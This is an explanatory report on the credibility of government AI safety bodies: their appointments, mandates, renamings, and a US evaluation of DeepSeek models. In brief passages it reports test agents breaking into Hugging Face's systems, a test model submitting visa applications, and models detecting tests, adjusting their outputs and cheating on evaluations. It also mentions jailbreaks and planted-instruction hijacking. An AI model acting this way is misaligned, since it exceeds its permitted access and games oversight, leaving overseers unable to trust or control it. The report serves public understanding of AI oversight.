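# Political Appointments and the Credibility of Government AI Safety Bodies

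## What are government AI safety bodies, and what makes one credible?

Government AI safety bodies are public organizations that test advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models, study their risks, or advise politicians about them. Most are new. The UK opened the first technical institute in November 2023, and it was the template for institutes in the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore, according to *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in the OECD's policy database. Private companies build the most advanced models, so governments that wanted to judge the dangers for themselves needed people who could examine those models. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) made this case for state expertise and promised to share the institute's work with the world.

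Politicians created these bodies and choose who runs them, what they may study, what they are called and often what they may publish. Anyone reading a test report therefore has to judge both whether the testers were competent and whether anyone pressured them. Technical credibility is the degree to which informed outsiders have reason to believe that a body does competent work and does not change its findings to please anyone.

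### Four kinds of body

A technical institute, or AI safety institute, employs scientists and engineers who test models themselves. The British one grew out of a government taskforce that began work in April 2023. Ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, dropping the word "safety". *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026) put its staff at roughly 100, from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Its US counterpart, now on its third name, is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency within the Commerce Department.

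An advisory council is a group of appointed outsiders who advise a government on AI but do no testing. In the United States, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) has this role. By November 2026 President Donald Trump had commissioned a report on AI risks from it, according to a White House statement in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story. A council has no laboratory, so its authority depends heavily on who its members are.

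A political task force consists of officials who carry out a leader's policy. Trump announced one, the Super Intelligence Force, on October 4, 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it, and its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. They report to the president and his chief of staff, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026). A task force is not failing when it follows the president's line, and nobody should expect independent findings from it. But it is a problem if the public mistakes its statements for those of a technical institute.

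The international scientific panel answers to no single government. The United Nations General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, with 40 experts from all regions. The panel, co-chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, published its first report on July 1, 2026 (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). Like a council, it weighs evidence gathered by others. In September it examined a breach in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel concluded in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that halting the incident did not guarantee that humans could keep more capable agents under control.

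### What an institute does when it tests a model

A test that the UK institute published on December 1, 2026 illustrates the work. Staff gave three OpenAI models a "cyber range", a simulated company network on which a model can practice attacks without harming anyone, to see whether each could find and exploit a route on its own. The design of this range, called Zero Energy, had gone through the kind of security review a careful firm would carry out, and the builders did not deliberately leave a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect performance where safeguards are working, as they are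 in the public product.

Tests for other dangers work in much the same way. Staff pick a harm, write tasks that stand in for it, try to get past the model's refusals, and record how far the model goes. The UK institute got models to share instructions for making chemical and biological weapons this way. Reading the results takes judgment, because models can often tell a test from ordinary use. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) cites detection accuracy of up to 80%, and notes that models adjust their outputs when they detect a test. A reassuring result therefore needs more scrutiny than an alarming one. When the program was new, the trade association techUK (2024) explained that the institute did not intend its evaluations to label models "safe" or "unsafe".

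Government AI safety bodies depend on AI companies for access to models. Only the developer has a model before its release, so testing it at that stage (pre-deployment evaluation) requires the developer's cooperation. A version with the safeguards off usually has to come from the developer too. As of early 2026, no law in Britain required companies to submit their models. The UK institute gained access by winning the companies' trust, and *Signals in the Noise* (2026) says no other independent body has achieved the same level of access. A company that dislikes how an institute behaves can be slower to share its next model.

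The institute depends on ministers for nearly everything else. The AI Security Institute's website lists it under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, while the UK government's *AI Security Institute* page lists it under the Cabinet Office. Either way, a department pays the staff, and ministers can decide whether a finding is published or stays in an internal memo.

### Seven points of political control

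Politicians can exert control over a body of this kind through appointment, dismissal, mandate, name, budget, reporting line and publication.

Specialists differ over which AI risks deserve attention, so whoever picks the director or the council members shapes the body's questions before it has any findings. When someone is dismissed, the people who stay learn what can get them fired. In April 2026 the US center's new director lost the post within days. A successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

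A body's mandate officially states what it is to study and why. A minister who narrows it can end a line of research without disputing any results. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* counts two shifts in the UK institute's mandate within 15 months, toward narrower national security concerns, although the OECD's entry describes the same renaming as a broadening. A name is easy to change, and recruits and foreign partners can learn from it what the government wants to hear about. In the US, a presidential order has changed even the technology's name. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of September 29 announced that Trump had replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence", and his preferred term, "Super Intelligence", is now part of the US center's name.

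A body's budget determines how many models it can test and whom it can hire. The US center receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget. The reporting line determines who hears a result first and who can ask for changes. Two former officials told the Associated Press that officials at the US center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Control over publication is the most direct of the seven. In August 2026 members of Congress began asking why the center had stopped releasing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. Those are the results a company or a minister is most likely to object to. The center has still published work on evaluation methods, and on November 24 it released a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for public comment.

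Some of these forms of control are more visible than others. A firing or a new name makes the news, but an informal reporting line became public only because former officials talked. Outsiders cannot tell a suppressed report from a test that nobody ran.

### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

Research on scientific advice offers a way to say what such interference damages. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, studied how expert knowledge reaches decision makers in water management, farming research, climate forecasting and fisheries. They found that information needs three attributes if anyone is to use it:

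- Credibility: the audience perceives the information as scientifically plausible and technically adequate.
- Salience: the information bears on choices the audience actually faces, and arrives in time.
- Legitimacy: the audience perceives the process behind the information as unbiased and fair, and as one that considered the relevant values and interests.

Information that falls below a threshold on any one of the three attributes tends to go unused, however well it does on the other two. The team's journal article, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), therefore recommends managing the boundary between experts and decision makers in ways that raise all three together. The framework is also used well beyond environmental issues. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* (2018) applies it to health advice, with "quality" and "relevance" in place of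 the first two terms.

Cash and colleagues observe that most people cannot check technical work themselves, so they judge it by the process, by who took part, and by the organization's record. This explains much of why appointments matter. If a minister replaces a respected director with a loyalist, outsiders may lose their reason for believing the results even if every test stays the same. Because perceptions can be wrong, technical credibility depends on the reasons outsiders have for believing the results, not only on whether they believe them.

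The attributes can work against each other. For example, supporters of the US center's new closeness to the White House argue that it could give the center more prominence and perhaps more funding. That would increase its salience, since decision-makers would be listening. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute the center's findings in deference to the technology industry, and this fear lowers the center's credibility even if officials never do so.

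Cash and colleagues had no formula for balancing the three, but they found places that had done it. In southwest Nebraska, farmers and state water managers wanted to know how fast an aquifer would drain under different rules. The farmers and managers chose the questions, such as what a cap on pumping would do. Federal and university scientists built the models, with peer review, and two local officials who answered to several constituencies mediated between the groups. Several water districts in Texas lacked such ties. In the late 1990s they were ready to restrict pumping but had no models that their own voters would find persuasive. The Nebraska case suggests that political involvement harms credibility less when it concerns which questions to ask than when it affects the answers.

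The UN panel draws members from every region so that all governments will accept its work as legitimate, but governments must not feel entitled to edit that work. Tony Oweke, who formerly represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, calls this balance a "fragile equilibrium" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026).

### Independence from whom?

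Formal independence is protection written into law or rules, such as fixed terms, limits on dismissal or a right to publish. Actual independence is how far a body decides its own findings and publications in practice. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), which proposes an independent body to judge AI companies' answers about who controls their systems, offers a quick test of independence based on who can remove a member and who pays them. The test is useful because anyone can apply it from public documents, but it won't detect informal pressure, such as a phone call from a minister's office. It also won't identify a director who has no legal protection but whom ministers have left alone.

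The UK institute scores poorly on the quick test because it is part of a government department. Yet it publishes research and has found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested. That record is decent evidence of independence from the companies. It is much weaker evidence of independence from ministers, because a flaw in an American chatbot does not embarrass the British government.

Industry exerts pressure differently, by controlling access to models and sometimes by paying evaluators. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) reports that outside evaluators typically work only when a developer opts in or commissions them, and that disputes over publishing findings have already begun. A public institute has a separate source of money but still needs access to the models. *Signals in the Noise* reports the concern that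 close collaboration risks regulatory capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the industry it oversees.

Governments can also have a stake in an evaluation's result. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a study of AI in policing, argues that an evaluator needs independence from both vendors and the government machinery that has "staked political capital" on AI's benefits. Pressures from companies and government can align when a government treats the success of its AI companies as a national goal. They can also diverge. OpenAI, whose models the US center might test, has urged policymakers to give the center more money and support. Moving an institute further from ministers also has a drawback, because companies cooperate with it partly due to the standing of the government behind it.

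### Observable signs of credibility

Outsiders can rarely see actual independence directly, but they can look for traces of it.

- Published methods. The UK institute has released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a developer who knows the exact test can train a model to pass it. It is harder to justify withholding a whole framework, as the White House was doing in September 2026 with the one it had finalized in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).
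- Unwelcome findings released. The most telling are those that embarrass whoever funds the body. A sudden halt after regular publication counts the other way.
- Stable leadership. Directors serve long enough to finish work they started, and leave for ordinary reasons. Long tenure can reward obedience as well, so this sign is weak on its own.
- Declared interests. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported links between the UN panel and donors who had financed AI companies it assessed. Early disclosure lets readers allow for such ties, whereas disclosure after a newspaper investigation invites them to wonder what else is missing.
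- Results that others reproduce or act on. Within a day of the Zero Energy report, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their resilience, as Constantin reported. Both bodies belong to the same government, so a foreign institute that repeated the test and got the same result would be stronger evidence.

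## Who chooses the members of AI advisory councils, and whom do they choose?

In the United States, the president or a cabinet secretary picks the members of AI advisory councils and can usually dismiss them at will. Company executives have held most of the seats on two prominent councils, one from each of the last two administrations. The European Union and the United Nations instead invite experts to apply, under written rules on nationality and outside interests.

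### Two American councils from before 2025

President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required the Department of Homeland Security to create an AI Safety and Security Board to advise on the use of AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and airports. The secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, chose 22 members and announced them in April 2024.

Thirteen of the board's 22 members were chief executives. Ten ran technology companies, among them Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. The other three ran an airline, an oil company and a defense contractor. Civil rights groups, think tanks and other nonprofits had five seats, and public officials had three. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford was the only university scientist. Mayorkas deliberately left out social media companies, which kept Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon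 Musk off the board.

In November 2024 the department published a voluntary framework, developed with the board, that divided responsibility for safe AI among cloud providers, model developers, infrastructure operators and others. Two months later, as Donald Trump's second term began, the acting secretary ended the memberships of all the department's advisory committees, which disbanded the board. An earlier secretary had picked its members, and the acting secretary could dismiss them with a memo, without having to find fault with their advice.

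A law Congress passed at the start of 2021 requires the government to have a National AI Advisory Committee. The commerce secretary must choose its members from universities, companies in different sectors, nonprofits and federal laboratories. The first 27 members began three-year terms in 2022. Miriam Vogel, who ran a nonprofit working on bias in AI, chaired the committee, and James Manyika of Google was vice chair.

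Those first terms ran out in the spring of 2025, and it is unclear whether the committee still has working members. The law stops a secretary from abolishing it by memo, but a secretary who does not want its advice can leave the seats empty. In the fall of 2026, the White House asked a different council for a report on AI risk.

### The president's science council

That council was PCAST, the president's outside advisers on science and technology. Presidents have had a body of this kind since Franklin Roosevelt set up a Science Advisory Board in 1933. Executive Order 14177 established the current one, according to the White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026). Trump signed the order in January 2025 but named no ordinary members for 14 months. The president chooses these members without a Senate vote.

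The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026) lists 13 members and two co-chairs, on a council that may have up to 24 people. One co-chair is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. The other is Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. By main occupation, the 13 members divide as follows:

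| Background | Number | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Large technology companies | 7 | Sergey Brin (Google), Safra Catz and Larry Ellison (Oracle), Michael Dell (Dell), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Lisa Su (AMD), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) |
| Smaller technology and energy companies | 4 | Jacob DeWitte (nuclear power), Bob Mumgaard (fusion energy), Fred Ehrsam (cryptocurrency and neurotechnology), David Friedberg (farm technology) |
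| Investors | 1 | Marc Andreessen (Andreessen Horowitz) |
| University scientists | 1 | John Martinis (physics, University of California, Santa Barbara) |
| AI safety researchers | 0 | |

Some of these people could go in more than one row. Ehrsam and Friedberg, for example, have also run investment firms. However they are sorted, only one is a university scientist and none studies AI risk for a living.

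Eight of the 15 people who served on the council in Trump's first term were university scientists, according to *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026). The other seven came from industry, but five of them were heads of research or chief technology officers and only two were chief executives. Taylor found a similar pattern under Clinton, Bush, Obama and Biden. The share of university scientists fell from just over half on Trump's first council to one in 13 on his second.

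The previous council had 30 members when Biden announced it in 2021, and 20 of them belonged to the national academies of science, engineering or medicine. The mathematician Terence Tao helped lead its working group on generative AI. Nvidia's member was its chief scientist, Bill Dally, whereas its member on the 2026 council is its chief executive. Only two of the 2026 members had served before, Su under Biden and Dell under George W. Bush.

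Critics objected to the lack of scientists. *Trump staffs science and technology panel with non-scientists* described the list as notable for an "almost complete absence of scientists", though it acknowledged that nine seats were still empty and that scientists might yet fill them. The headline is slightly exaggerated. Martinis shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in Physics, and several of the executives trained as researchers, including Su, who has a doctorate in electrical engineering, and Mumgaard, who has one in plasma physics. But someone who has run a company for a decade brings a different kind of judgment and different obligations from someone who still does research.

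The administration's case begins with the council's purpose. In his order, Trump called it a national security imperative to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" (Fortune, 2026). Kratsios said the council would look at what new technologies mean for American workers and how the country can keep its lead. Sacks said it would make recommendations so that America "leads—and wins" in AI. The people who run American chipmakers and reactor builders are reasonable people to ask about what is holding those companies back. The White House promised to name more members soon.

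This argument is reasonable for a council on competitiveness. The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) calls for a fair balance of viewpoints in light of the work a committee is to do. But the council's work changed seven months after Trump named its members, when his officials asked them to assess the dangers of AI.

### The Super Intelligence Force and its request

The officials who asked belong to the Super Intelligence Force, a task force announced by Trump. He had met the leaders of the largest American AI companies the week before the announcement, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). In the announcement, which ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026) reproduced, he assigned the Force to coordinate the government's efforts so that America "continues to lead the World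 in Super Intelligence" and said it would protect the interests of all Americans.

Clayton, the intelligence director, chairs the task force and leads it with three others: Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, undersecretary of defense Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who joined the government to run its personnel office. None of the four is a scientist. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the vice president, the secretaries of defense and the Treasury, and Sacks are also members.

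The Force has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). It can use the powers its members already hold in their own departments, but otherwise it depends on companies' cooperation. This fits the administration's general approach. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that when the White House presented its accord with AI companies in September, the vice president praised working with the companies rather than regulating them. Trump has called the accord "morally binding".

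At its first official meeting, on October 15, the Force adopted a charter and agreed to commission a report from PCAST. Semafor's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026) listed the three areas of risk that the report is to evaluate:

- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure;
- biosecurity and "dual-use" applications, meaning those that could serve both peaceful and harmful ends;
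- "model control and accountability".

The last of these areas is the closest to what AI safety researchers study, and no member of the council works in AI safety. It also affects AI companies most directly, because any finding about who should answer for a model's behavior is relevant to their legal liability.

Clayton told CNBC that the meeting had also set up protocols and various committees, according to Reuters' *US’s AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026). Michael is to build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and similar problems. The Next Web's *Trump’s AI task force starts work* (2026), citing other news coverage, reported that the meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. After an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, however, the leaders publicly told companies that they would not tolerate late notification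 or inadequate fixes.

The Force has 120 days from the charter's adoption to settle how the government should handle AI, so the deadline is in mid-February 2027. PCAST had not yet met when it received its assignment. *THE WEEK OF NOV 2, 2026* (2026), a newsletter of the American Institute of Physics, listed the council's first meeting among the coming events. According to the official notice, members would advise the Force.

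The administration canceled the meeting on November 6, the day it was due to take place (Sunil, 2026, *Trump administration cancels tech panel meeting including Nvidia, Meta CEOs*). The Energy Department's website briefly listed November 13 as the new date, but the department then retracted it by email. The midterm elections had been held three days before the cancellation, and technology stocks were falling on fears that Democrats would regulate AI more strictly. The headline of the Washington Examiner's *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang* (2026) placed the decision "after anti-AI midterm results". The timing suggests a motive but does not prove it.

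As of December 4, 2026, there was no sign of the PCAST report. The White House issued a statement on the Force's meeting with AI companies the day before, and Reuters' *Trump administration officials meet with signers of AI accord* (2026) described commitments on auditors and internal controls but no progress on the report. The report was not yet late, but the council had about ten weeks left to cover three large technical subjects. It had just lost its first scheduled meeting, and its members had little specialist staff of their own for these subjects.

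Another weakness is that the people asking for the advice overlap with the people giving it. Sacks co-chairs the council and also sits on the Force. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* described him as a key architect of the administration's AI agenda who left his White House job to join PCAST. He will therefore help write an assessment of policies he shaped, and then help receive it. Kupor was for many years a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, Andreessen's firm. Kratsios's double role is less unusual, because the president's science adviser has often co-chaired the council.

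### Three panels with written rules

Three international panels show what governments can do when they limit their own freedom to choose.

Article 68 of the EU's 2024 AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts. The European Commission, the EU's executive, selects up to 60 members after an open call, for renewable two-year terms. At least 80% must be nationals of the EU or of associated countries in the European Economic Area. Every member must be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models, which would exclude Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Members must also not take instructions from anyone, and they must publish a declaration of interests.

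The EU panel also has a formal power that PCAST lacks, which is to alert the Commission when it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a serious risk across the EU. The Commission's AI Office then has to consider whether to act. The panel's weak point is that the Commission, which enforces the AI Act, chooses the experts who may tell it that its enforcement is too lax. The Commission also has to decide how independent those experts must be, which is not obvious when many university researchers have accepted grants or computing power from AI companies.

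The UN secretary-general runs an open call and proposes the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and the General Assembly appoints them for three years. Members serve in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN employees are ineligible. More than 2,600 people applied. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the proposed list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

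Company ties do not disqualify anyone from the UN panel, but candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts. This rule is weaker than the EU's, and the press reports of donor links mentioned earlier suggest that disclosure has not resolved concerns about conflicts of interest. The United States and China have far more leading AI researchers than other countries, but the nationality cap limits them to two seats each, which kept some people with deeper knowledge of frontier models off the panel.

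The *International AI Safety Report* uses a third method. Governments commissioned this review of research on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI after a summit in Britain in November 2023. Thirty countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD (an organization of mostly wealthy countries) each nominated one person to an expert advisory panel. The nominees comment on drafts, but the chair, Yoshua Bengio, and a team of independent writers decide what goes in. Nearly 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025, and companies commented as reviewers. The panel's rules come from an agreement among governments, and no law fixes its members' terms, so this model depends heavily on the chair's reputation and on governments continuing not to interfere with the writers.

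| | Who chooses | Size | Nationality | Term | Ties to AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCAST | The president | Up to 24 | No quota | At the president's pleasure | Executives may serve |
| EU scientific panel | European Commission, after an open call | Up to 60 | At least 80% from the EU and associated countries | 2 years, renewable | Independence required, with public declarations |
| UN panel | General Assembly, from the secretary-general's list | 40 | At most two per country | 3 years | Allowed if disclosed; at most two people per employer |
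| *International AI Safety Report* panel | Each participating government | 30 countries and 3 organizations | One nominee each | Not fixed in law | Companies comment on drafts but do not write them |

Written rules make favoritism easier to spot, because anyone can compare the list of members with the criteria. They do not guarantee good members, since a determined Commission could still find 60 independent experts who all agree with it. The president did not have to set criteria for PCAST, so its list cannot be checked this way.

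### Do companies have to judge their own products?

The best argument for putting industry representatives on these councils is that companies know things nobody else does. They see their models months before the public, and they keep the records of what went wrong in testing. In a recent case, AI companies had discovered weaknesses in cryptography that they did not publish in full. At the December meeting, according to Reuters, the companies and the Force "reiterated the government's assessment" that the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. Very few outsiders had seen the findings, so very few could have contributed to that assessment or checked it.

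This argument is reasonable, but it supports a different council from the one Trump appointed. A council that wants to learn how models behave should ask the heads of research and safety testing, the sort of people who held the industry seats on earlier councils. A chief executive mostly knows what those people have reported. His council also leaves out companies with some of the most relevant knowledge. Fortune noted the absence of Altman and Musk, and nobody from Anthropic is on it either. Of the six companies that met the Force in December, only Google, Meta and Nvidia have a founder or chief executive on PCAST.

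The argument against appointing industry members is that they have a financial stake in the council's conclusions. According to Sunil, Democrats in Congress plan bills that would require independent testing of advanced AI systems and clarify when companies are liable for harm. If PCAST concluded that developers cannot reliably control their models, its report would help the sponsors of those bills. Huang and Su sell the chips that AI companies use to train models, Ellison's and Catz's company rents out computing power, and Andreessen invests in AI startups. Anything that slowed the building of larger models would probably cost all of them money.

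The companies represented have different interests. Meta might gain from a report that was hard on OpenAI or Anthropic, neither of which would have a representative there to object. Bias could therefore make the report too severe in places as well as too lenient. Rivalry among the companies doesn't make up for their lack of independence, because competing companies can still all prefer not to have binding rules.

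Defenders of executives can reply that university scientists have interests too. Martinis has his own quantum computing company, and academics compete for industry grants. Executives may also take the risk of a catastrophe seriously because their companies would suffer from one. Researchers can measure how far money influences expert advice, as they have with the votes of outside advisers to the US drug regulator who had ties to manufacturers. But PCAST has a credibility problem even if its members act in good faith. If the council reports that the risks are manageable, readers will not be able to tell whether its members reached that view because of the evidence or because of their position. The same finding would be more credible from a panel without industry ties.

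Advisory bodies can use companies' knowledge without letting them make the decisions. The *International AI Safety Report* takes comments from companies, but its writers decide what to accept. The EU panel can ask the Commission to demand information from a model's provider. Both resemble the Nebraska groundwater case, in which farmers helped choose the questions but scientists built the models. PCAST could similarly assign its technical chapters to outside researchers, publish their names and let them record disagreements. It could also fill some of its empty seats with people who study AI risk. The Homeland Security board had almost as few scientists as PCAST, but its civil rights and nonprofit members could at least raise objections within the board.

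Independent advice matters more because the administration is also relying on companies to check themselves in other areas. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may let the industry set up its own organization for safety and security standards. The companies in the accord have agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, and aim to have committees of their own boards review their compliance a month later. An auditor whom a company selects and pays may still do honest work, but someone without a stake in the company would have to confirm it, and PCAST is currently badly placed to do that.

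## How did the US AI Safety Institute's name and mandate change?

The US center has had three names in three years. When the Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025, officials also dropped its work on discrimination and AI-generated content, kept its testing of models for national security dangers, and added the testing of Chinese models. The renaming in fall 2026 replaced "AI" with "SI" but did not change the center's tasks.

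### A safety institute inside a measurement agency

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It required developers of the largest AI models to report their training runs and safety tests to the government, and it directed NIST to write guidelines for testing AI. Two days later, during the British government's AI safety summit, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the Commerce Department would create an AI Safety Institute at NIST to do much of this work.

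Commerce officials gave the institute a broad mandate to develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and to provide places where researchers could study new risks and known harms. The institute's May 2024 strategy covered risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. In it, the institute's leaders also argued that safety would help American industry, because people adopt technology they trust and adoption speeds up innovation. They made this argument a year before Trump's officials added the word "innovation" to the institute's name.

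The institute's testing was narrower than its mandate. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the institute access to their models before and after release. The institute and its British counterpart then tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their public release. The tests covered biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development, but not discrimination. The institute's work on AI-generated content consisted of guidance, such as a November 2024 report on ways to label and detect it.

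All of this depended on companies' consent, because the institute could not block a release or fine anyone. No law established the institute, and bills to do so stalled in Congress in 2024, although dozens of companies and advocacy groups had asked for such a law. Because the institute had been created by a commerce secretary, the next secretary could remake it without Congress's approval.

### The revoked order and the rewritten agreement

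Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, and three days later told officials to review everything the government had done under it. The revocation ended the reporting requirement for developers. The institute survived because the Commerce Department had set it up under its own authority, and its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic also remained in place. In a December order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump called Biden's policy an "attempt to paralyze this industry".

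Outside researchers saw the change of direction in early March, when NIST sent a new cooperative research agreement to the more than 200 companies, universities and nonprofits in a consortium that worked with the institute. Wired compared it with the version members had signed and reported that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the list of skills it wanted from them. NIST now asked members to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". It had also cut passages on tracing the origin of content and labeling synthetic content, and it asked one working group for testing tools that would strengthen America's global position in AI.

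An agreement of this kind governs what partners contribute, and members who studied discrimination could continue elsewhere with other funding. But asking partners to shift from demographic to ideological bias affected the technical quality of the work as well as its tone. NIST had measured demographic bias for years, including in a large 2019 study of how face recognition error rates differ by race, sex and age. It did not know how to measure ideological bias. It had no comparable record there, and people disagree about what an unbiased answer would be.

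### What changed in June 2025

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), on June 3, 2025. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations" had operated "under the guise of national security" and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". This describes the institute poorly, since it had never issued a binding rule. The closest thing to regulation in Biden's order was the reporting requirement, which a different Commerce bureau handled and Trump had already revoked.

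The six tasks that followed are more informative than the quotation. The table sets them beside the institute's earlier commitments.

| Subject | AI Safety Institute, 2023–2024 | CAISI, from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements with developers | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| National security risks | One of several kinds of risk | The main focus, limited to "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" |
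| Guidelines and standards | For safety, security and testing | For security; standards remain voluntary |
| Work with defense and intelligence agencies | A joint task force from November 2024 | Continues, with a longer list of tasks |
| Individual rights and discrimination | Included | Absent |
| AI-generated content | Standards for authentication | Absent |
| Foreign AI models | No separate task | Test them for abilities, security flaws, backdoors and "malign foreign influence", and track their adoption |
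| Foreign governments | Build a network of safety institutes | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" and secure US dominance of standards |

The six tasks don't include the word "safety". Officials kept most of the laboratory work, since the 2024 tests of Claude and o1 had already concentrated on biology and hacking. The word "demonstrable" could matter more in the long run. A test can show today that a model writes working attack code, but nobody can demonstrate in the same way that a future model will escape its developers' control. The phrase "such as" leaves staff room to study that possibility, and they have done some related work. The center's research blog, for instance, has covered AI agents that cheat on evaluations. But a manager who wanted to stop such work could cite the mandate as a reason.

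The new tasks also gave the center interests of its own. Lutnick made it the industry's "primary point of contact" in government and asked it to represent the United States against foreign regulators. A measurement body can do these jobs honestly, but they affect its credibility. If the same staff promote American standards abroad and judge whether American models are better than Chinese ones, readers have reason to check those comparisons more carefully.

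Some supporters of the old institute were nonetheless relieved. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the change a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). He pointed to the focus on security flaws and on testing both domestic and foreign models, and said Congress now had to provide enough money and authority. His group had campaigned for a permanent institute, so it had a motive to welcome the center's survival, but it was right about the testing. The center also stayed inside NIST, as the agency's acting director confirmed a week later in a presentation to its outside advisers (Burkhardt, *NIST Announcements*, 2025).

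Carson's description is less accurate for people who had worked with the institute on discrimination or synthetic media, because that part of its mission ended.

### Testing Chinese models for party talking points

Trump released his AI Action Plan in July 2025 (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). In the plan, the administration told the center to study leading Chinese models for alignment with "Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" and to publish the results where appropriate. It also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guide to managing AI risks. Yet the plan also gave the center a role in research on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and on methods for keeping AI systems under control. Both are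 central topics in AI safety, although the plan did not use that term.

The center published its first large study of Chinese models on September 30, 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, a May 2025 update of R1, and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Staff used 19 benchmarks, some public and some built by the center. They downloaded DeepSeek's weights, the files that make up a trained model, and ran them on their own servers instead of using the company's online service.

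| What the center measured | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Tasks in science, mathematics, programming and hacking | The best American model led on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20% more of the programming and hacking tasks |
| Cost | Expense of reaching a similar score on 13 benchmarks | GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model |
| Hijacking | Planting malicious instructions where an AI agent would read them during a task | Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow them, on average |
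| Jailbreaking | Making openly malicious requests with a common trick for getting past refusals | The updated R1 complied with 94% of requests, against 8% for the American models |
| Party narratives | Asking about subjects on which the Chinese Communist Party promotes misleading accounts | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many of these accounts |

The department presented these numbers as a victory. NIST wrote in its headline that the evaluation "finds shortcomings and risks". Lutnick credited Trump's plan for the evaluation, said that American AI "dominates", and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous and shortsighted. Eric Hartford, a developer of open models, called the study a political hit piece in a response essay. He objected that the center had found no backdoor, spyware or data flowing to China, and that people who run DeepSeek's weights on their own computers send the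 company no data.

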